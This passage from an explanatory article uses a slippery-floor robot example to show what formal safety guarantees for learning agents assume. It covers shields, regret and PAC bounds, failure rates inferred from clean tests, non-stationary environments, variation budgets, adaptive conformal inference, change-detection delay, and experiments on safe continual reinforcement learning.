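# Formal safety guarantees for learning agents: what they assume about continual learning and open environments

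## What a formal safety guarantee says about a learning agent

A formal safety guarantee is a theorem that an agent will avoid a specified harm, either always or with at least a specified probability, if stated assumptions hold. An agent is any system that observes, acts and observes again, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that edits files. A learning agent also adjusts its behaviour based on experience, often by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Engineers already use proofs to verify aircraft controllers and medical-device software. Learning agents are harder to verify because nobody writes down their behaviour in advance and it may keep changing after the proof is complete.

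Every formal safety guarantee is a theorem that covers only certain agents, environments, time spans and harms. Its conclusion is proven for those cases but implies nothing about others, so its practical value depends on how much of an agent's operation it covers.

### A robot, three holes and a slippery floor

Take a floor of fifteen cells. The robot (R) starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach a charger (C) at the right end. Three cells in the bottom row are holes (O).

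```
.  .  .  .  .
R  .  .  .  C
.  O  O  O  .
```

The robot can try to move north, south, east or west. The floor is slippery, so the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.95 and slides one cell south instead with probability 0.05. Walls stop it at the edges.

The standard way to write this down is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the fifteen cells), a starting state, a set of actions (the four moves) and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed, possibly with some randomness.

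The environment is everything that receives the robot's actions and returns its observations, including the real floor, draughts and any passing cat. A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions, here the MDP. A specification is a precise statement of what counts as harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form, in which the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the initial state must not exceed a threshold. A verifier is a procedure that checks a policy or an action against the specification, given the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme on the world model, specification and verifier, and defends it against the objection that the world is too complex to model.

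A verifier needs only arithmetic to check a policy on the grid. Suppose the specification allows a 1% chance of falling into a hole. A policy that heads straight east makes three moves from cells directly above a hole, so it falls with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, and the verifier rejects it. Another policy climbs to the top row, goes east along it, and climbs back whenever it slides, so it falls only if it slides twice in a row. At each of the three dangerous columns, the chance f of falling before moving on satisfies f = 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95f), which gives f ≈ 0.26%. The total chance of falling is about 0.8%, so the verifier accepts this policy.

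### The general form

Most guarantees for learning agents are variants of one statement:

**For every environment e in a class E, an agent running algorithm A violates specification S within T steps with probability at most δ.**

Each of the five letters hides an assumption.

The guarantee depends mostly on E. In the calculation above, E contains only the floor whose slide probability is exactly 0.05. If nobody knows that probability, E has to be larger. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state of an unknown MDP, put an interval around each transition probability, and then compute a shield, a program that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions. Their shield keeps the agent within the risk threshold under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. The result has two separate probabilities,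 the confidence that the intervals contain the true transition probabilities (95% in their experiments) and the chance of a violation if they do. In the same experiments, shields computed from single best estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples.

Even so, samples alone are not enough for the method, because they cannot prove that the robot will never slide north, however often it has moved without doing so. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know in advance which transitions are possible, or that the probability of every possible transition is at least some known minimum.

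The symbol A can stand for one frozen policy or for an entire learning procedure. The shield theorem covers every policy that stays within the shield, so it still holds if the learner keeps changing its policy within those limits. A theorem about one trained policy doesn't cover later updates to that policy.

S covers only the harms that someone wrote down. A robot that avoids the holes but rams the charger satisfies the specification above. In formal methods, a safety property is strictly one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. This definition includes "the robot never falls in" but excludes "the robot eventually reaches the charger."

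The guarantee covers only the first T steps, so if T = 15, a robot that falls at step 16 has still met its specification. Small errors in the world model also matter more over longer horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 steps.

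The bound δ may limit the risk of a single decision, of one run, or of the agent's whole lifetime. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that computes the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk stays within a threshold. The paper's sample code sets the horizon to 15 steps and the threshold to 5%.

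On the slippery floor, a step east from the start has a 95% chance of bringing the robot to the edge of the first hole, and retreating from there carries a 5% risk of falling in. The step's risk is therefore 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the shield allows both moves. But a robot that keeps moving back and forth between the two cells will have fallen in by its seventh retreat with probability 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The 5% limit applies only to a single decision, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. Heck and colleagues describe this problem for shields that judge each action locally. They also prove that it can't be fully solved, because no shield can both keep every policy within a probabilistic safety threshold and leave every policy that was already safe unchanged.

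### Four kinds of guarantee, and the first day

Guarantees differ in what they permit on the day when somebody first switches the agent on.

A **certain** guarantee has δ = 0, which means that no run in any environment in E ever violates the specification. On the slippery floor, every cell in the middle three columns carries some risk, so the only policies with a certain guarantee keep the robot in the leftmost column, where it never reaches the charger. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), methods that offer certain guarantees rely on strong prior knowledge, such as the exact dynamics of the system or a formal abstraction of it.

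A **probabilistic** guarantee allows failure with a probability of up to δ, where δ is above zero, and the failure can happen on the first run. If a thousand identical robots each make one run with δ = 1%, the guarantee allows about ten falls. A weaker kind of guarantee, used in methods based on constrained MDPs, limits only the expected amount of harm. An average damage of one unit per run could mean one unit every run or a thousand units once in a thousand runs.

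**Bounded regret** compares the agent with a stated alternative, usually the best policy available. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define it exactly for agents that act in episodes. Let Δₖ be the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the policy the agent uses in episode k. The regret after T episodes is the sum Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, typically like √T, so the average gap shrinks towards zero.

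A regret bound measures performance and counts harm only as lost reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for a fall, and a theorem bounds its regret over T trips by 100√T. No agent can lose more than 1 per trip, and 100√T is larger than T until trip 10,000. The robot could therefore fall on every trip until then, which is a hundred days at a hundred trips a day, and still satisfy the theorem. It could also keep falling forever, because falls on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on add up to a regret of only about √T. Dann and colleagues note that under an optimal regret bound, infinitely many patients could still receive the worst possible treatment, and that the bound does not distinguish a few severe errors from many slight ones.

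They compare regret with another common criterion, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), which limits the number of episodes in which the agent does worse than the best policy by more than a chosen ε. Those episodes can all come at the start. One of their theorems shows that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even across all problems with just two options and random rewards. To keep expected regret low on every problem, the agent has to keep trying each option forever, in case the one that looks worse is in fact better. This is sensible when the options are advertisements, but alarming when one of them might be a hole.

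Under an **asymptotic** guarantee, the agent's policy converges to a safe or optimal one as time goes to infinity. The guarantee doesn't restrict what the agent does in any finite period. Dann and colleagues also introduced a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC, which limits the mistakes at every level of ε at once and does imply convergence. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an algorithm meeting this criterion can still use a very bad policy at some late but finite time. Dalrymple and colleagues accept asymptotic convergence as a form of guarantee, but in their ranking of verifiers, guarantees count as strong only if a bound holds after a finite amount of computation.

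### Three thousand clean trials

Many safety claims rest on tests and use no world model. Suppose engineers send a robot across a floor 3,000 times and it never falls. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no falls is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ ln 20 / 3,000 ≈ 0.1%, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

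The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate of falls were 0.1% per trip or more, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe. Even a rate of 0.1% is significant for a busy robot, because at a hundred trips a day it means a 9.5% chance of at least one fall on the first day.

The number of failure-free test episodes required grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate to be ruled out. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 such episodes to show with 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand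 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure.

The figure of 0.1% needs several things to be true at once.

The trials must come from the same distribution as the trips in deployment. Kaur shows that if all the failures lie in situations that are very rare in testing and very common in use, a clean test record places no limit on the failure rate in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. It probably fails less than once per million miles (the confidence, by the formula above, is 63%). But if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. Engineers then have to decide how much the old miles should count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports that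 existing practice is often to keep all such evidence or discard all of it, and proposes a way to count it at a reduced weight.

The policy must be the same in all 3,000 trials and afterwards. If the robot updated its policy halfway through, only 1,500 trials tested the current policy, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it learns after every trial, each policy has been tested only once, and one clean trial supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 95%. The earlier trials may still count for something if learning usually improves the robot, but that is a further assumption, which the clean record does not establish. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives certificates for agents from failure-free tests, assumes without testing that results carry over to deployment, and it lists improvement across attempts among the things that can break this assumption.

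The definition of failure must stay the same throughout. A tester who counts only falls has not measured collisions, and a stricter judge would find a higher failure rate in the same recordings.

The trials must be independent, but test prompts often come in families built on one template, and runs of a robot may share a battery or a lighting condition. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant and concludes that assuming independent, identically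 distributed tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Salako and Zhao propose including doubt about the assumption in the calculation and accepting a weaker bound.

The engineers must also have fixed the number of trials beforehand. If they restart the count after every fall and stop at the first run of 3,000 trials without one, they will eventually get such a run from any robot that does not fall every time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition for a related quantity, the probability that the next session reveals a kind of failure not yet seen. Its bound stays valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop testing. The basic version still requires independent inputs from one fixed deployment distribution and a procedure that reliably recognises failures. Extensions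 partly relax both requirements.

### Three questions to ask of a proof

A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing. The regret bound of 100√T is vacuous for the first 10,000 trips. Intervals for the slippery floor can also give a vacuous bound. With fifteen states, four actions and fifteen possible next states, there are 900 transition probabilities to estimate. If each interval misses the true value with probability up to 5%, adding up the 900 risks shows only that the model is wrong with probability at most 45, and no probability can exceed 1. To get 95% confidence in the whole model this way, each interval may miss with a probability of only about 0.0056%, which requires wider intervals or more samples. Li and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the distribution of failures, the only limit on the probability of unseen failures that can be set before looking at data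 is the trivial limit of 1.

When a bound does rule something out, three questions remain, which people often confuse: whether the proof is valid, whether its assumptions hold for this agent in this place, and whether its specification is the right one. A computer can settle the first, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof of any length. The second is an empirical question about floors, drivers and software updates, and checking the proof can't answer it. The third is a question about what people want.

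*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses the systems engineering distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). Both can miss whether the proof's assumptions hold. If somebody polishes the slippery floor, the robot falls in even though its proof is still valid and its specification still sensible.

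Learning after deployment and acting in an open environment, one in which things can happen that the model does not represent, put most of their strain on that question. The proofs lean on six assumptions above all:

- **Stationarity.** The probabilities that govern the environment do not change over time; the slide probability stays at 0.05.
- **A closed environment.** The model represents every state, action and effect that can occur, or, for an agent that learns its model, the true environment is among the hypotheses it considers.
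- **No traps.** The agent can recover from every mistake; someone lifts the robot out of the hole and it tries again.
- **A fixed policy or learner.** The policy, or the learning procedure, that acts in deployment is the one that the proof covers.
- **Limited scale.** The model, the world and the length of the run stay small enough for the bound to exclude something.
- **A fixed objective.** The goal and the definition of harm remain what they were when someone wrote the specification.

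## Stationarity: environments whose rules stay the same

The proof about the slippery floor assumed a slide probability of 5% for every move of every trip. If cleaners polish the floor and the robot slides on 6% of its moves, the policy that travels along the top row falls on about 1.1% of its trips, which breaks the 1% limit. If the robot slides on 10% of its moves, it falls on 3.3% of its trips. The limit holds only while the slide probability stays below about 5.6%.

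Most guarantees for learning agents either rule out such changes by assuming stationarity or rely on one of two related assumptions about data. The three assumptions fail in different circumstances, so it matters which one a guarantee relies on.

### Independence, exchangeability and fixed rules

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each point comes independently from one unchanging probability distribution. The bound from 3,000 clean trials holds only if the trials are i.i.d. Data are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely.

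*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a stationary MDP as one in which the distribution of the next state and reward, given the present state and action, is the same at every time step. The data from such an environment are usually dependent. A robot in the second cell of a row cannot be in the fifth cell one step later, and shuffling the record of its positions would make it seem to jump about the floor. Its positions are therefore neither independent nor exchangeable, even though the slide probability never changes. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require only that the rules stay fixed, meaning that each time the robot tries to go east from a given cell, the outcome comes from the same distribution.

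Statisticians who study time series use yet another definition, calling a series stationary if its distribution stays the same when it is shifted in time. In reinforcement learning, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) explains, the word means that the environment is fixed. If a robot always starts on the left and drifts to the right, its positions form a non-stationary series even if its environment is stationary.

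A proof about a learned model relies on the rules staying fixed at two steps. It pools past observations, which makes sense only if the slide probability was the same in March and May, and then it assumes that the resulting estimate still holds in June. Collecting more past data makes the estimate more precise but gives no further reason to think that it applies in June.

### Kinds of change

The mildest departure from stationarity is a single shift, where the rules change once and then stay the same, as when the cleaners come. In gradual drift, the rules change a little at each step, as when the floor wears down. In an adversarial sequence, the rules can change in any way at any time, including the way that is worst for the agent. "Adversarial" means only that the proof assumes nothing about how the rules change, not that anyone is hostile.

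Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the frequencies of situations change but their consequences stay the same, from concept drift, in which the consequences change. More evening trips would be a covariate shift, and a polished floor would be concept drift. The survey also separates changes that come from outside from changes that the agent causes. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars is a change caused by the agent, and several of the theorems below exclude such changes.

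### When the trips stop resembling the trials

Engineers can extend the 3,000-trial bound to a changed environment if they know how much it has changed. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the distribution of trips in use is within 0.02 of the distribution in testing, then no event, including a fall, can be more than two percentage points more likely than it was in testing. The bound on the chance of a fall per trip therefore rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. At a hundred trips a day, the upper limit on the chance of at least one fall on the first day rises from 9.5% to 88%.

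Further testing under the old conditions barely helps. Three million clean trials would bring the bound down to 2.0001%.

The 2.1% is a worst case, because it assumes that all the probability that moved went into falls. Engineers with a world model can often calculate a tighter bound. If the slide probability rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the distribution of each step moves by 0.02, and the distribution of whole seven-move trips may move by up to 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13%. But engineers can calculate from the model and the new slide probability that the top-row policy's risk rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%. If they have only a clean record, they can't tell whether a change of 0.02 is harmless or deadly.

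They rarely know that the figure is 0.02, either. Before deployment there are no trips from the new distribution to measure, and afterwards every trip they measure carries the risk. If the shift is that a child now crosses the floor on one trip in fifty, engineers who watch the first twenty trips have a 67% chance of seeing nothing unusual. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) makes the same point about an earlier method that stays valid for any shift up to a chosen size. That method has to fix a conservative margin in advance because it has no data from which to estimate the shift. Another method the paper describes reweights the old data to match the new conditions, but it needs an accurate ratio of new to old probabilities and works only for covariate shift.

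### Putting the clock into the state

Any environment is stationary if its state includes enough information. If the state includes the time as well as the robot's cell, "on 3 May the floor is slippery, on 4 May it is not" is a fixed rule, and the MDP is stationary by definition. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that treating the whole history as the state always yields a Markov process, though one that may be prohibitively large.

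The reply is correct, and a verifier who already knows the rules for every date can use it, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn them. A state such as "seventh cell, step 400" occurs at most once in the robot's life, so the robot never observes it twice, and it has no observations of "seventh cell, step 401" when it needs them. The intervals around the transition probabilities would therefore run from 0 to 1. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* describes the same obstacle. It notes that any change can be folded into a hidden state, but that this leaves a single sequence of interaction, and learning from it requires additional structure.

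Putting time into the state replaces the assumption that the rules stay fixed with an assumption about how they change. The new assumption may be easier to defend, but it still needs justification. If a floor is slippery every night and dry every day, the only time information the state needs is the hour, and old data become useful again because hours recur. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) assumes instead that the rules vary smoothly, so that no policy's performance changes abruptly. It acknowledges that there is little hope of finding a good policy for the future if the rules change arbitrarily.

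### Variation budgets

Some guarantees assume a limit on the total amount of change but no particular pattern. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among K options with random rewards between 0 and 1. It measures the change at each step as the largest change in any option's mean reward since the step before. The variation budget V is an upper limit on the sum of these changes over the run. The change can come in a few jumps or in thousands of tiny movements.

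The paper compares the agent with an oracle that picks the best option at every step. No agent can guarantee regret of lower order than (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) after T steps, and the paper gives an algorithm that achieves this to within a factor logarithmic in K. When nothing changes, the regret can be as low as order √T.

The lower limit can be derived as follows, ignoring K and constants. Suppose the run consists of blocks of L steps, and in each block one option, chosen afresh at random, gives ε more reward on average than the rest. An agent needs about 1/ε² tries to notice a difference of ε. If L is about 1/ε², each block ends just as the agent is finding out which option is better, so it loses roughly ε per step, or εT in all. Each new block uses about ε of the budget, so V ≈ εT/L = ε³T. Hence ε ≈ (V/T)^(1/3), and the total loss εT is about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

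The same calculation shows why the guarantee fails when total change grows in proportion to time. If the world changes at a steady rate v, then V = vT and ε ≈ v^(1/3), which does not shrink however long the agent runs. At a change of one thousandth per step, the agent loses about a tenth of the reward range at every step. A floor that wears down a little every day changes in this way. A longer memory doesn't help, because it makes the agent's estimates less noisy but also includes more stale observations. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between remembering and forgetting.

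Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first bound of this type for reinforcement learning in general, where actions also affect the next state. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, then obtained regret of order

D × B^(1/4) × S^(2/3) × A^(1/2) × T^(3/4),

where S and A count states and actions, B is the total variation in rewards and transition probabilities, and D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy. One version of their algorithm doesn't need to know B. If B grows in proportion to T, the bound does too.

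For the slippery floor with its holes filled in, D is about 6.4 moves. If B is 1 and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, this formula's bound exceeds T, and is therefore vacuous, for the first 36 million moves.

The holes have to be filled in because Cheung and colleagues assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. They also assume that the environment changes independently of what the agent does, which excludes the aggressive drivers. Traps remain a problem even when the agent can forecast part of the future. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) gives an example in which the agent must enter one of two rooms at the start and can never leave. Only one room ever gives rewards, and they start just after the agent's forecast ends. Regret then grows in proportion to T for a forecast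 of any fixed length.

### Safety rules that move

Because regret bounds set no separate limit on harm, work on safety uses constrained MDPs, which attach a cost to each action and require the policy's expected cost to stay below a threshold. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues proved that if the costs can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both its regret and its total violation growing more slowly than T, when regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight that meets the constraint on average. That policy may exceed the threshold early because lower costs later make up for it, but an agent early in the run can't know whether those lower costs will come.

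Better results are possible with a variation budget B. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves regret of order K^(4/5) × B^(1/3) over K episodes, with zero constraint violation, in an environment whose rewards, constraints and transitions all change. The zero refers to the expected sum of violations, so episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset episodes that violate it. The result also holds only when K exceeds a threshold given in the theorem. For episodes of fifteen moves on a floor with fifteen cells and four actions, that threshold is more than 10⁵⁰ episodes.

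Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, do not let safe episodes offset violations, because avoiding a collision today doesn't undo a crash yesterday. When the transition probabilities stay fixed, regret and violation are both of order √T + C in their theorem. C, the "corruption", is the sum over all episodes of the distance between each episode's average rewards or costs and the fixed values that best fit the whole run.

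A lasting change adds far more to this measure than to a variation budget. Suppose the damage from brushing against a wall rises by 0.1 halfway through a run of 10,000 episodes and stays at the new level. The change adds 0.1 to the variation budget, but the corruption is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500. Because the corruption grows in proportion to the length of the run, the bound no longer shows that the average violation shrinks. The same increase would add only 5 if it lasted fifty episodes, so these theorems suit temporary disturbances. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes part of the difficulty for problems without states. Its C counts only changes in the constraints, so rewards may vary freely without weakening the bound on violations.

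The strongest recent result assumes that the safety rules stay fixed. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) lets rewards change arbitrarily but draws costs from one fixed distribution. An agent that starts with a policy known to satisfy the constraint by some margin can then learn without ever violating it, with regret of order √T. The agent first searches safely for a policy with a wider margin, and halving the starting margin may double the search time. Engineers without a known safe starting policy have to use an earlier algorithm that permits violations during the search.

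When the safety rules change over time, the theorems assume some knowledge of how they change. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) assumes in one of its two settings that the agent knows how much constraints and transitions will vary within each stretch of the run. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of a violation over a forecast horizon if the agent's uncertainty about future conditions is calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Past forecasts can provide evidence of calibration, but only if forecasting has not become harder since they were made.

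### A guarantee for any sequence at all

One method assumes no limit on how much the environment changes, but its guarantee is weaker. It builds on conformal prediction, which puts a set around a prediction that contains the true value with a chosen probability. A robot might predict its braking distance and use its past errors to choose an interval that should miss the true distance at most 10% of the time. If the old and new data are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones, and the 10% bound follows from this alone. On a polished floor, the new errors are larger than the old ones, so this argument no longer applies.

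Gibbs and Candès's remedy, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the interval after every round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the working miss rate used to set the interval at round t, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly.

The proof takes a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval includes every possible value and can't miss, so αₜ goes back up. If αₜ rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ comes down. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates and rearranging gives, for every sequence of data,

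|average miss rate over T rounds − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a target of 10%, a starting value α₁ of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, or 0.0091, so the robot will miss between 909 and 1,091 times, however the floor changes.

But the result doesn't limit when the misses happen. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips a week, and for nine calm weeks every interval contains the true distance. Each hit raises the working rate by 0.001, so after 900 hits it has climbed from 0.1 to 1.0 and the interval has shrunk to nothing. In the tenth week the floor ices over and all 100 predictions miss. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which brings it back to 0.1. The average miss rate over the ten weeks is exactly 10%, but every miss fell in the one dangerous week. Repeating this pattern ten times gives 10,000 rounds with the same average.

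The update rule does limit how long such a run of misses can last. With these settings, any n rounds in a row contain at most 0.1n + 102 misses, so at most 113 misses can occur in a row. After that, the robot gets an interval that includes every possible braking distance, which is always correct but doesn't help it decide when to brake.

Results on real data can be better than this. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices and measured coverage in moving windows of about two years. Their adaptive method performed well on all twelve stocks they examined. They displayed four for which a non-adaptive method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, an average over two years could hide poor coverage during the worst weeks of a crisis.

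Their theory recommends a larger step size when the world changes faster, but nobody knows the rate of change beforehand. In a sequel, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they run several step sizes in parallel and favour those that have recently done well, which yields a regret bound over every time interval of a given width. They also respond to an objection by Bastani and colleagues that the original method may reach the right average only because errors in opposite directions cancel. They report experiments in which the new version does not behave that way. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee for arbitrary shifts weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data stream. A Bayesian bound on harm also does without i.i.d. data, but it requires the true environment to be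 among the agent's hypotheses, so it belongs with the guarantees for closed environments.

### Harm before detection

Engineers can also rely on the old guarantee until the environment changes. The agent monitors its surroundings, and when something looks different, it stops or switches to a cautious policy until someone proves a new guarantee. This is sensible for a single clear shift, but no guarantee covers the time between the change and the alarm.

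Sequential statistics gives an estimate of the gap. If a detector may raise an average of one false alarm per N observations, the shortest delay it can guarantee is roughly ln N divided by the relative entropy between the new and old distributions. Relative entropy here measures how much evidence each new observation supplies. Suppose the slide probability jumps from 5% to 10%, and the engineers accept one false alarm per 10,000 moves. The relative entropy is about 0.021 per move, so the delay is around 450 moves, or about 60 trips. At the new risk of 3.3% per trip, the robot falls twice on average before the alarm goes off.

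Smaller changes take longer to detect. A rise from 5% to 6% is enough to break the 1% limit, but each move provides so little evidence of the change that detecting it takes about 9,300 moves. That is about 1,400 trips, or two weeks at a hundred trips a day, in which the robot would fall about sixteen times, compared with eleven on the old floor. These figures assume that the detector knows exactly what change to look for. It may not observe a change such as a new hole in the robot's path until the robot falls in.

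Even an agent that adapts without waiting for an alarm may violate its safety constraints whenever the environment changes faster than it can adapt, as *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. The paper proposes treating the agent's speed of adjustment as part of the safety constraint. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) tests a system that combines this idea with constraints that shift along with current and predicted conditions. Over 30 runs under the strongest level of change tested, fixed constraints reduced violations compared with unconstrained learning but remained vulnerable, and the adaptive system had the fewest violations, though not zero. These results are experimental, so they don't bound violations outside the conditions tested.

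### What happens when the robot loses a leg

The most detailed experiments on learning safely while conditions change come from Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They built three simulated environments. In two of them, a running robot, either a two-legged "half-cheetah" or a four-legged "ant", must move forward as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. Every million time steps, it loses legs or gets them back. In the third, a robot arm repeatedly closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, and must not tip a coffee mug that is in the way. The safety rule in each environment stays the same, and only the robot's body or task changes.

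They compared eight algorithms. PPO is a standard method with no safety mechanism. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are safe-learning methods that add a cost constraint. PPO+EWC and experience replay are continual-learning methods designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) does this by penalising changes to the network parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The other two are their own combinations of safe and continual learning. Safe EWC adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the reward, and CF-EWC gives less protection to parameters associated with unsafe behaviour, so the network can overwrite them.

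The table gives their averages over five random seeds. Cost measures either time above the speed limit or the tilt of the mug. Forgetting is the drop in performance when the agent returns to an earlier task, as a share of what it had gained by learning.

| Algorithm | Cheetah: cost | Cheetah: forgetting | Ant: cost | Ant: forgetting | Arm: cost | Arm: forgetting | Arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
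| PPO | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 0.02 | 112,210 | 0.44 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 0.30 | 68,818 | 0.56 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 0.28 | 1,010 | 0.00 | 55,758 | 0.03 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 0.24 | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 | −0.62 | 1% |
| PPO+EWC | 6,423 | 0.24 | 11,062 | 0.01 | 130,253 | 0.37 | 88% |
| Experience replay | 667 | 0.17 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 0.05 | 25,014 | 0.07 | 14% |
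| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 0.22 | 11,209 | 0.01 | 126,259 | 0.51 | 79% |

On the running robots, Safe EWC has the lowest cost and forgets little, though it runs more slowly than the methods that ignore safety. Experience replay looks safe on the cheetah mainly because it barely learned to run, and it ran out of memory on the other two environments. On the arm, every method with a cost below 60,000 fails at least 86% of the time. The arm's costs vary so much between runs (for PPO, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean) that small differences in that column are weak evidence.

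The result most relevant to stationarity is that CPO's violations jumped when the arm's task switched from the faucet to the button, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task came up a second time. CPO had learned to spare the mug while closing a faucet, but this did not carry over to pushing a button. Safe EWC's violations did not jump in this way, but it completed 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

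Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not solve the problem, and that satisfying safety constraints is fundamentally in tension with avoiding forgetting. Their own results show that the tension is not universal, since CPPO-PID forgot no more than plain PPO on the cheetah and incurred less than a tenth of the safety cost. Their conclusion about existing methods is harder to dispute, because the tests were easy in two ways. The agents were told of every change, so there was no delay in detection, and the constraints were soft, so a tipped mug added to the safety cost but did not end the trial.

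## Closed environments: a model that includes everything relevant

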